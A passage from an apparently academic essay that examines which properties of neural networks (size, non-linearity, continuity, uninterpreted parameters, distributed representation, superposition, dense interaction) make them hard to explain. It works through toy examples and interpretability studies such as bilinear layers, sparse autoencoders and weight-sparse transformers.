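- SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. At a noise level of 20%, its maps were much less clear for the binary networks, which needed only about 2% to 6%.
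- GradCAM highlights whole regions of an image. For most of the binary networks it picked out strange regions, often in the background, and one map was completely blank.

Widdicombe and Julier judged the maps by eye. All three methods also rely on gradients, and the sign function has no useful gradient, so the methods may be unsuited to these networks.

When they are small, networks with two-valued units can be very easy to read. Leblanc and Germain (2022), in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, kept the weights continuous and restricted only the outputs of the hidden units. One of their networks predicts the price of a house in hundreds of thousands of dollars. It starts from 1.00 and adds:

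- 1.27 if the median income on the block is above 65.46 (thousand dollars)
- 1.01 if the median income plus 0.59 times the median age of the houses is above 63.56
- 0.60 if the median income is above 28.20
- 0.36 if the block has more than 622 bedrooms
- 0.27 if the median age is above 20 years

For an income of 40, an age of 30 and 700 bedrooms, only the last three conditions hold, so the network predicts 2.23, or $223,000. Leblanc and Germain attribute the network's readability to its modularity and lightness. They stopped adding units once it matched the accuracy of a small decision tree. Without this limit, their method produced a network with 158 hidden units for the same task, which would be much harder to read.

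As Søgaard predicted, binarisation has not made large networks transparent. But this result does not isolate the effect of continuity, because binarising a network also adds to two other suspected sources of opacity. It replaces smooth functions with abrupt steps, and it usually requires more units.

### Lines with bends

Søgaard thinks that the usual activation functions are easy to understand. A ReLU works like a simple income tax. Someone who pays nothing on the first $10,000 and 20% on the rest owes 0.2 · max(0, income − 10,000). To show that two non-linear steps in a row are still manageable, he gives this example:

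f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4·f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

For x = 10, neither condition holds, so g is 10. For x = 20, f is 20 and g is 4 · 20 + 3 = 83. For x = 40, f is 124 and g is 499.

Søgaard describes this as a sequence of ReLUs, but strictly speaking it isn't one, because its graph has jumps. At x = 15, g leaps from 15 to 63, and at x = 30 it leaps from 123 to 379. The graph of a ReLU network can bend but never jumps. It is easy to repair the example:

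f(x) = x + 2·max(0, x − 30)

g(x) = f(x) + 3·max(0, f(x) − 15)

For the same three inputs, this gives 10, 35 and 195. The graph has a slope of 1 up to x = 15, 4 from there to x = 30, and 12 after that. A function with only two bends is easy to follow, so non-linearity is not sufficient for inference-opacity.

### What non-linearity does to depth

The case against non-linearity is stronger for networks with many layers, because linear layers collapse into one however many there are. Suppose one layer computes h1 = x1 + 2·x2 and h2 = 3·x1 − x2, and the next computes y1 = 2·h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2. Substituting the first pair of formulas into the second gives:

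y1 = 5·x1 + 3·x2

y2 = −2·x1 + 3·x2

These four weights compute the same function as the original eight. A hundred such layers would have 400 weights, and multiplying the layers together would again leave four. An expert could therefore ignore the network's depth when working out what it computes.

With ReLUs, each layer can double the number of straight pieces in the graph. Take a layer of two ReLUs that folds the range from 0 to 1 in half:

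t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If another layer applies t to the result, the output rises and falls twice. After ten layers, the graph is a zigzag with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, although the network has only 20 hidden units and 61 parameters. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 ReLUs to produce the same graph, because each adds at most one bend.

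This weakens Søgaard's reply that a long chain of ReLUs is hard to follow only because of its size, since the zigzag network has very few parameters.

Still, having many pieces does not make a model opaque. Anyone who knows that each layer folds the range in half can explain the zigzag. If the weights were irregular, there might be no such pattern, and an expert might have to describe the pieces one by one.

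### Layers that multiply

Researchers can test what activation functions contribute by building networks without them. Each unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. The layer is still non-linear, but it doesn't apply a function such as ReLU to each unit's output. For example, if x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, a single bilinear unit can compute XOR by multiplying (x1 − x2) by itself.

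In such a layer, every output is a sum over pairs of inputs, with one weight per pair. The XOR unit, multiplied out, is x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2². Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use a standard technique called eigendecomposition to rewrite these sums as:

output = λ1·(v1·x)² + λ2·(v2·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern of inputs, v·x measures how well the input x matches it, and λ is the pattern's importance. The patterns don't interact, so researchers can study them one at a time. Together, the patterns give exactly the same output as the original layer. For the XOR unit, the only pattern with nonzero importance is the difference between the two inputs.

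Pearce and colleagues tried this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Only a small fraction of the 512 patterns for each digit mattered much. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns detected the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detected the bottom part. Keeping only a handful of patterns reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The top patterns were also similar across separate training runs, scoring 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

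The patterns are computed from the weights, without running the network on any images, and they can reveal its faults. Some networks had patterns that focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign that these networks had learned quirks of their training data. Adding noise to the training images made the patterns clearer. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, also found that noise and a penalty on large weights helped. So these layers were readable partly because of how they were trained, and not only because they lacked activation functions.

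The method is harder to apply to language models. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that combines a negation, such as "not", with a negative word to predict a positive one, but they acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example. For most of the features they examined, two patterns were enough to approximate the feature's strength when it was active with a correlation above 0.75, which can still leave up to 44% of the variation unexplained. They also did not read this structure from the weights alone, because they first had to find the features by training additional networks on a dataset.

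Bilinear layers did as well as common alternatives for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. If they are easier to read, as these results suggest, then activation functions are probably part of what makes the weights of ordinary layers hard to read. But the decomposition works on only one layer at a time. Each additional bilinear layer doubles the highest power in the formula, so the output of ten stacked layers could involve products of 1,024 inputs. Even without activation functions, complexity multiplies with depth unless the layers are linear.

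### Fathomable and intelligible models

Some philosophers give linearity a special status. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect its parts, even if there are too many to take in together. On his view, a small linear model is both, a large linear model is only intelligible, and the most advanced systems are neither fathomable nor readily intelligible.

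Søgaard objects that a model doesn't have to be linear to be fathomable. One example is a rule that outputs "confident" if a Naive Bayes classifier gives a class a probability above 80% or below 20%, and "not confident" otherwise. For the classifier of boxes and cylinders, the rule outputs "not confident" for a box (64%) and "confident" for a cylinder (17%). The rule isn't linear, because its output changes from "confident" to "not confident" and back as the probability rises, but it is obvious how it works.

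Zerilli could accept this. In the passage Søgaard quotes, Zerilli says that linear models are intelligible and that small ones are fathomable, which doesn't imply that no other models are.

Søgaard also points out that networks can generally be translated into decision trees. He infers that if networks are unintelligible, decision trees must be too, and that only size can resolve this paradox. But the translation can greatly change a model's size. The zigzag network has 61 parameters, while a tree that lists the pieces of its graph needs 1,024 leaves. The tree is that large because the network is both deep and non-linear, so explaining opacity by the tree's size doesn't rule out non-linearity as a cause.

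It isn't always clear what "linear" means in these papers, either. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) adopts Zerilli's distinction and gives random forests as an example of models that are highly complex but linear. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, so it can compute XOR, which no linear model can. But a person can inspect its parts one by one, as with a linear model, and both may be intelligible for that reason rather than because of linearity.

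### A large weight for an input without a signal

Duede adds that in a simple linear regression, one can read off directly how the elements depend on each other. This is true of the model, but it can be badly wrong about the world, as Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 for models that decode brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus some noise, and another sensor records only the noise:

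x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best linear model for recovering the signal is x1 − x2, because the noise cancels out. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 5, the sensors record 8 and 5, and the model outputs 3. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although it records only noise. A neuroscientist who took the weights as a map of brain activity would wrongly conclude that activity at the second sensor falls when the signal rises.

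She could avoid this mistake by checking how each input varies with the model's output. If the signal and noise are independent, x1 tends to rise with the output and x2 is unrelated to it, so a map of these relations would highlight only the first sensor. But she needs recordings as well as the weights to make this map.

An expert can explain every output of the model by saying that it subtracts the noise, so the model itself is not inference-opaque. The mistake is about how the model relates to the brain. Linearity makes it easy to see what a small model does with its inputs, but not why a particular input is useful.

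### The role of each property

Non-linearity seems necessary to some of the combinations of properties that make networks inference-opaque. Without it, a deep network's layers collapse into one, so any opacity that comes from how the layers work together must depend on non-linearity. Other opacity can remain, because a single linear layer with a million arbitrary weights still has no short description. There is less reason to think continuity is necessary, because binary networks can also combine many layers, and researchers still find the large ones opaque.

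Non-linearity is not sufficient for training-opacity, because standard decision trees are non-linear and their rules come from statistics of the whole dataset. Removing continuity or non-linearity does not make a network's training transparent either. Binary networks usually keep a real-valued copy of every weight during training. Gradient descent adjusts the copies, and the network calculates with their signs. The sign function's slope is 0 almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not use it to adjust the copies. Engineers therefore substitute a rule that treats the slope as 1 between −1 and 1 and as 0 elsewhere.

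Even with six weights, this procedure is hard to reproduce. Tarraf and colleagues' event-by-event model of training behaved like an ordinary program at first, but its average error began to differ from the program's after about three passes through the data. They traced the discrepancy to the weight updates but did not explain it further. Multi-layer linear networks avoid the sign function, but their training is still non-linear because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

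## Parameters without assigned meaning and distributed representations

In the brain-recording example, a neuroscientist could easily misinterpret the model's two weights. In a deep network, nobody has said what the inner weights stand for, and some philosophers think this is why networks are hard to understand. Others suspect that the inner quantities do have meanings, but that each meaning is spread over many units.

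### An equation with meanings and a network without them

Florian Boge has argued in detail that deep networks lack meaning in this way. He compares them to the equation for a damped oscillator, such as a weight that bounces on a spring until it comes to rest. A common form of it is:

X″ + γ·X′ + ω²·X = 0

X is the position of the weight, X′ its velocity and X″ its acceleration. γ depends on the friction, and ω depends on how fast the weight bounces. The same equation can describe a chemical whose concentration oscillates around a baseline. X then stands for the concentration, and scientists reinterpret the other symbols to match.

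Boge's example of a network is the XOR network with nine parameters. Its inputs can stand for the truth of two statements or for two diodes in a circuit, and the meaning of the output changes accordingly. The meanings of the weights and biases don't change, because they had none to begin with. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can understand a mechanism through a model only if the model's parts represent things in a way that makes the mechanism intelligible.
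2. In a traditional scientific model, scientists give the symbols such meanings.
3. In a deep network, they give meanings only to the inputs and outputs, and training adjusts everything in between.
4. A deep network is therefore instrumental, however well it predicts.
5. So it can't provide an understanding of the mechanism without help from other knowledge.

A model can be unrealistic without being instrumental. Schelling's checkerboard is a very unrealistic model of a city, but each coin on it represents a person who might move house.

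Kieval (2026) also supports the third premise, arguing in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that scientists who apply a generic network usually skip the interpretive work that establishes what a model represents.

A referee objected to Boge that some units in image-recognition networks respond to edges or hues, and that many researchers look for such units. The referee added that a trained network might have developed an internal model of the patterns in its data, and that people could learn from that model directly. Boge replied that models are tools that conscious agents use, and he doubts that networks are such agents. In his view, an internal model doesn't exist unless scientists construct it themselves, and the term is a metaphor for the fact that interpreting a network can lead people to new models.

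This reply may be right about what a model is, but it makes instrumentality depend on what people have done with a network. When the modular-addition network finished training, nobody had assigned a meaning to its weights. Nanda and colleagues then worked out that it placed numbers on circles and added angles, so people could now say what the weights were for, even though the weights had not changed.

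Duede is more sceptical of such discoveries. One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. Its builders saw that activity in the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge about chemistry. Duede objects that they had assumed from the start that the layers represent something chemical, and had no independent reason to believe it. His objection works well against people who merely look at a network's activity and see a familiar pattern, but it is less convincing against experiments like Nanda's, which removed particular frequencies to test whether the network depended on them.

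### Spectral lines and clusters

Boge's conclusion is about understanding the world, whereas inference-opacity concerns why a model gives its outputs. His own examples show that a model can be instrumental without being inference-opaque. One is the small XOR network. Another is the Rydberg formula from the nineteenth century, which predicts the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R·(1/n1² − 1/n2²)

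Here R is a constant that physicists fitted to measurements, and n1 and n2 are whole numbers. For n1 = 2 and n2 = 3, the bracket is 5/36 and the wavelength λ is about 656 nanometres, which matches hydrogen's red line. Until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, nobody knew what the whole numbers stood for. Physicists could still explain every prediction by going through the arithmetic, but they couldn't explain why the formula worked for hydrogen.

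Søgaard makes a similar case with latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing directly. Scientists often use them, for example to show that black holes exist or to measure bias in medical diagnoses. He suggests thinking of a hidden unit as a latent variable or a weighted mixture of inputs, no more mysterious than the variable for mass that he adds to a decision tree.

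Mass is a poor example because everyone already knows what it means, so a tree that uses it has a compound variable but not a meaningless one. Søgaard's other examples are better. In k-means, for instance, the clusters need not correspond to anything people have a name for. Suppose six customers visit a shop 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13 times a month. With two clusters, k-means can place the centres at 2 and 12. It then puts a new customer with five visits in the first cluster, because 5 is closer to 2 than to 12. The shop owner may later call the second cluster "regulars", but she doesn't need that name to explain why the new customer was put in the first.

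Each centre does have a meaning in terms of the data, since it is the average of its cluster. But Boge puts ordinary statistical models with such parameters in the same instrumental class as deep networks, at least when no richer theory lies behind them. The example also shows that a lack of assigned meaning doesn't make training opaque, because anyone can calculate the final centres from the customers in each cluster.

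A more serious objection is that these calculations are very short. People can explain them directly in terms of the inputs, so they don't need meanings for the steps in between. To explain a calculation with a million steps, they would need to group the steps into larger units they can name. Søgaard answers that this is again a matter of size, though he concedes in a footnote that parameters can play more or less complex roles. For example, a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers.

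Size only partly explains opacity, however. A million steps with helpful names can be much easier to explain than a million without them, just as code is easier to follow when its variables have descriptive names rather than a1, a2 and so on. Instrumentality is not sufficient for inference-opacity, but it can keep a long calculation opaque until someone finds good names for its parts.

### A kind of opacity found only in networks

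Boge argues that only deep networks are what-opaque by comparing them with computer simulations. In a simulation, scientists start with concepts and write them into the program, which determines how the starting values lead to the result. A deep network finds useful features in the data by itself, and scientists may have no concepts for those features.

Boge supports this with a study from particle physics. In 2014, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson compared deep networks with shallow ones and with boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. Some inputs were close to the raw measurements, such as the momentum of a particle. Others were quantities physicists had calculated from these, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The deep networks outperformed the other methods when given only the basic measurements. Adding the calculated quantities helped the deep networks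 only a little, but it helped the other methods a lot. The deep networks had apparently extracted much of the information in those quantities without the physicists' formulas.

Søgaard replies that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. He lists five other learning algorithms that produce large, instrumental models and train them incrementally. One is the online random forest, and the rest are mostly kernel methods, which make a prediction for a new input based on its similarity to earlier ones.

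The list shows that other methods share these three properties. But it doesn't show that they also find features for which people have no concept, which is what Boge thinks is special. Counting random forests as instrumental here is also odd, because they consist of decision trees, and Søgaard himself says that a node in a decision tree corresponds to an input feature, which corresponds to a property of something in the world.

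Boge later qualified his position in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), which argues that networks develop substructures that serve some of the functions of concepts without being concepts. Networks might then succeed because of features that nobody can recognise. Deep networks are the most prominent systems that combine complex learning with very flexible functions, but Boge adds that the same may apply to other such machine-learning systems, and mentions Theseus, a program physicists used to design quantum-optics experiments.

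Boge and Søgaard disagree less than they seem to, because Boge mostly compares networks with simulations and traditional models, while Søgaard compares them with other machine learning models. A property can also be sufficient for opacity without being unique to networks.

### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

Søgaard doesn't test distributed representation separately. The idea is much older than today's deep networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe it as representing each thing by a pattern of activity over many shared units, whereas local representation gives each thing its own unit. They call distributed representation less familiar and harder to think about than local representation.

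They recommend it anyway because it has useful effects, such as spreading knowledge automatically to similar cases. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. If they then learn that other apes don't, they will lower their estimate for gorillas again.

Five units are enough to reproduce this. Two are active for every ape, one only for chimpanzees, one only for gorillas and one only for orangutans, so each ape activates three units. The score for "likes onions" is the sum of the weights on the active units, and all weights start at zero. Whenever the score is wrong, a learning rule divides the correction equally among the weights on the three active units.

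| After learning that | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Orangutan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chimpanzees like onions | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| orangutans do not | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0 |

The first fact raises three weights to 1/3, two of which also count towards the score for gorillas. The second fact lowers the two shared weights to 1/9, so the score for gorillas falls, although neither fact is about gorillas. The score for chimpanzees also falls and would need another correction.

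No single weight contains the fact that chimpanzees like onions. The best explanation of what the first shared weight means would mention both facts. Duede argues that when a representation is distributed over the whole network, changing any one weight changes how everything is represented, so we have no reason to expect individual units to have separate meanings. In the ape example, changing a shared weight does change all three scores. But the model has only five weights, and anyone can explain its scores and how they came about. A distributed representation is therefore not sufficient for inference-opacity or training-opacity.

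Local representations, in which each unit stands for one concept, don't guarantee transparency either. Hinton and colleagues warn that people who wire up such a network by hand may only think they understand it. If the network's behavior depends mainly on interactions between the units, knowing what each unit stands for may not be enough to predict what the network does.

The ape example is also easier to interpret than a real network because someone chose its units and labelled them. In a trained network, an expert would see five columns of numbers and have to work out that two of them stand for apes in general.

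### Three colours in two dimensions

A more recent theory is that networks often represent more features than they have units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer's activity as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and a feature as a direction in that space. For example, in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

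A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions. If it has to represent three features, their directions must overlap, and Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
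- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read out a colour, one multiplies the activity of each unit by the corresponding number in the colour's direction and adds the results.

| Active colours | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readout for red | Readout for green | Readout for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
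| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts of −0.5 for the absent colours are interference, which occurs because the layer represents three features in only two dimensions. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it removes the interference when only one colour is active. When red and green are both active, the ReLU still gives the right two colours, but at half strength. When all three are active, the layer's activations are the same as when none are.

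The code therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red (red at 1/3 and nothing else) produces the same activity as salmon (red at 1, and green and blue at 2/3). If at most two of red, green and blue are ever active, however, every colour has its own point in the plane.

A layer with activation functions may contain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features. Unit 1 in the colour example is active for all three colours, positively for red and negatively for the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a language-model neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An expert would not find a single meaning for it, however long she looked.

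Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the networks represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, four features shared the two dimensions as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, the directions of all five formed a pentagon.

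This happens because collisions become rarer. If each of five independent features is absent 80% of the time, two or more are active together in about 26% of cases. At 90%, this falls to about 8%. The pentagon causes more interference than the triangle because neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readouts for its two neighbours are each 0.31, and a ReLU doesn't remove them because they are positive. A bias of −0.31 removes them but also lowers the correct readout to 0.69.

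Larger layers have far more room. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a lower limit on the worst overlap between n directions in d dimensions:

√((n − d) / (d·(n − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, which the triangle reaches, so no arrangement can do better. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions the bound is 0.03, though possibly no arrangement reaches it.

They also prove how many features can be active at once before a ReLU readout misidentifies which ones are active. In a layer with d units and n features, with the best-spaced directions, the readout is correct for every combination of up to roughly √d active features. If the active features are random, it is nearly always correct for up to roughly d/log n. Ignoring constant factors, a layer with 10,000 units and a million features could handle any 100 active features, or about 700 random ones.

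These results assume that each feature is either on or off and that the reader already knows all the directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also assume that the activity in real networks breaks down into a few active features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

### Finding the directions

Researchers who study a trained network don't have a list of its directions. One way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. If h is the activity of the layer, the autoencoder calculates:

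f = max(0, E·h + b)

reconstruction of h = D·f

The list f has one entry per candidate feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction, usually with its length fixed at 1. Training adjusts E, b and D to reduce the following loss:

squared distance between h and its reconstruction + λ·(sum of the entries of f)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers then look at which inputs make each entry of f large and try to name that entry. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention that others have used this method to break down activity in the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B into interpretable concepts.

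In the colour example, an autoencoder with three entries can find the three directions if only one colour is ever active. But the penalty makes it underestimate the colours' strength. With λ = 0.2, the loss for a full-strength red is 0.2 if the autoencoder assigns it a strength of 1, but only 0.19 if it assigns 0.9.

A worse problem arises if red and green often occur together. Reporting both at full strength incurs a penalty of 0.4. If the autoencoder has a spare entry, it can use it for the direction halfway between them, which we could call yellow. A single yellow entry at strength 1 reproduces the activity exactly, with a penalty of 0.2. Training therefore favours a list that includes yellow, although the layer represents only red, green and blue. An expert who read the list would describe every input correctly but might be wrong about how the network works. To find out, she would have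 to change red and green separately and see how the later layers respond.

The method also assumes that each feature is a single direction, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work that found features with a more complicated shape. The modular-addition network is a simple example, because each of its circles takes up two dimensions. An autoencoder could represent a circle with many separate directions, perhaps one for each of the 113 numbers, but that would make it hard to see that the network adds angles.

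Even a perfect list of feature directions may be too long to help much. Listing a million directions in a layer of 10,000 units takes 10 billion numbers, a hundred times as many as the 100 million weights that connect two such layers. Researchers need only part of the list to explain one output, since few features are active at once, but they would need some way to summarise the list to explain what the network does in general.

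### Several meanings with room to spare

Polysemantic units can have causes other than superposition, so making layers larger may not eliminate them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Lecomte and colleagues that units can also acquire several meanings incidentally, because of noise or because training penalises activity, rather than because the network has too few dimensions.

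It is easy to construct a layer like this. Suppose two units carry two features, A and B:

u1 = A + B

u2 = A − B

Both units respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because there are as many dimensions as features. Anyone who knows the formulas can recover the features exactly, because A is half the sum of the units and B is half their difference. Elhage and colleagues explain that in some parts of a network, such as word embeddings, nothing encourages features to line up with single units. One could rotate all the directions and adjust the next layer's weights to match, and the network would compute the same function. Activation functions break this symmetry because they act on each unit separately.

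Superposition doesn't have to affect every unit. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a network may reserve some units for its most important or most frequent features and represent the other features in superposition across the remaining units. Attempts to prevent superposition have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes an activation function that increased the number of units with a single meaning but made other units harder to interpret, so it may only have moved the difficulty from some units to others.

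### Reading the code without the key

The three-colour layer is in superposition, yet it is easy to read. If at most two colours are active, a simple rule recovers their exact strengths:

strength of a colour = (its readout − the lowest readout) / 1.5

For red and green at full strength, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the rule gives 1, 1 and 0. The rule also works for unequal strengths. With red at 1 and green at 0.4, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. A ReLU would miss the green, but the rule detects it. So superposition is not sufficient for inference-opacity. It isn't sufficient for training-opacity either, because an engineer can choose the three directions by hand, without training.

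Someone who blames superposition could fairly point out that this reader was told which directions matter and what they stand for, while experts who study a real network see the activity of its units but aren't told either. With only two dimensions, though, an expert could work this out herself. If she plotted the layer's activity for many inputs, and most of them contained a single colour, she would see three lines of points spreading out from the centre. She could then tell from the inputs on each line which colour it stood for. The sparsity that makes superposition possible also makes the directions easier to find. She can't make such a plot in 10,000 dimensions, and an autoencoder is an imperfect substitute.

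Whether a representation counts as superposition also depends on the definition of a feature. If the same expert described the two units as "redness" and "green minus blue", she would have two features in two dimensions, and nothing would overlap. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. They prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, but they call this definition slightly circular.

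This definition fits their hypothesis that real networks behave like noisy versions of much larger, sparser networks. If they are right, Søgaard could argue that a network with a few thousand units may be opaque because it behaves like a much larger one. He would then be counting features instead of parameters, but even a very large number of features can follow a simple rule. For example, a thousand directions spaced equally around a circle would be in superposition in two dimensions, and one sentence is enough to describe them.

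## Combinations of properties and the difficulty of explaining a network

For each property examined so far, there is a model that has it and that people can explain. Søgaard himself raises the objection that this proves little, because deep networks are large, continuous, non-linear, instrumental and incrementally trained all at once. Five properties form 31 possible combinations, and he tested only the five that contain a single property.

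If size is sufficient by itself, as he believes, then so is every combination that includes it. The objection therefore matters only if size isn't sufficient, as the vote with a million equal weights suggests. A combination of properties might then be sufficient even though none of them is sufficient alone.

Søgaard replies that not all deep networks have all five properties. Many have no non-linear activation functions, and others use only two values. This is a good reply to the view that networks are opaque only when they have all five, but it doesn't show that the five together are insufficient for opacity.

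### Online random forests

Søgaard also offers a counterexample, the online random forest. It outputs the majority vote of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, and the trees change as new examples arrive. He counts these forests as large, instrumental and incremental, but says that people usually consider them inference-transparent.

The example of a large online random forest conflicts with Søgaard's own claim that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. If the forest is transparent, that claim is false. If its size makes it opaque, it isn't a transparent model with all three properties. Søgaard avoids the contradiction by concluding only that small online random forests are transparent, so that instrumentality and incrementality together are not sufficient. That seems right, but the objection was about combinations that include size, and small forests provide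 no evidence about those.

It is also doubtful that large forests deserve their reputation for being easy to explain. Suppose a forest has 500 trees, each of which applies 20 tests to an input, and 290 of them vote "yes". An expert can read the path through each tree, but the paths behind the "yes" votes contain 5,800 test results, and she can't easily explain why, in general, inputs like this one win a majority. Zerilli counts large ensembles among the models too cumbersome for a person to work through.

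The modular-addition network is a better counterexample because Nanda and colleagues could explain it, even though it is a trained network that is large, continuous, non-linear and instrumental. If months of research count as inspection, even these properties together are not sufficient for inference-opacity, and other networks are probably opaque partly because of something that is not on Søgaard's list.

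### Systems that resist division into parts

One candidate is dense interaction among a network's parts. Søgaard mentions in passing that the interdependencies in dense networks add to their complexity, but he doesn't test them as a separate property.

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained why interaction matters for understanding a system. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. In his example, heat passes easily between the cubicles of one room in a building but slowly through the walls between rooms. Soon after a disturbance, the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. An engineer can therefore study one room at a time, and she needs only one temperature per room to predict temperatures across the building.

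A system takes less work to understand when its parts form groups that interact as wholes. If any two of 1,000 parts can affect each other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts form 100 groups of ten, there are 4,500 pairs within the groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, or 9,450 in total. Simon suspected that complex systems without such a structure might largely escape our understanding.

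Scientists usually explain a mechanism by dividing what it does into simpler tasks and then looking for the part that performs each task. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argue that this strategy fails if the parts affect each other so strongly that no part has a task of its own. They discuss neural networks as systems of this kind.

Two inputs interact only if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so a network can have many connections without having many interactions. In the majority vote, a million inputs feed into one unit, but each vote adds the same amount to the sum whatever the others are.

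Dense interaction is not sufficient for inference-opacity either. In the nine-parameter XOR network, every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, and the effect of each input depends on the other input, but the network is easy to explain. Combining dense interaction with large size is still not sufficient. For example, a model with a million inputs might output 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any input flips the output, and the direction of the flip depends on all the other inputs, but one sentence describes the model completely.

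A more plausible combination is many parts, strong interactions among most of them, and no short rule that covers these interactions. In Mackie's terms, the density of interactions would then be a necessary part of a sufficient combination.

The modular-addition network supports this idea. It is nearly decomposable when described in terms of frequencies, because it simply adds the scores of its five circles at the end. A network's density can therefore depend on how people describe it, and superposition could make a sparse system look dense.

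### Networks with few connections

Engineers can test the role of density by training networks with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to continue Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

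They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with every other unit frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits from the sparse models severely harmed performance, which suggests that the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

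The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections:

1. One unit in the first layer is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first of these units to find the opening mark and copies the value of the other.
3. A positive value leads to a double mark, and a negative value to a single one.

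Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The complete model did make errors on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the explanation was correct, because it predicted a mistake that nobody had looked for.

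The experiment also separates density from size. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. The wider model was therefore easier to explain, even though it was larger if zeros count as parameters and the same size if they don't.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes an even more direct comparison, because two of its models have the same number of parameters.

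Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on children's stories. They left the weights dense but allowed only eight units per layer to be active at a time, so few units could interact on any one input. To score a unit, they had a language model describe it from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether other texts would activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

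| Model | Units per layer | Limit on active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Same accuracy as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Same size as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

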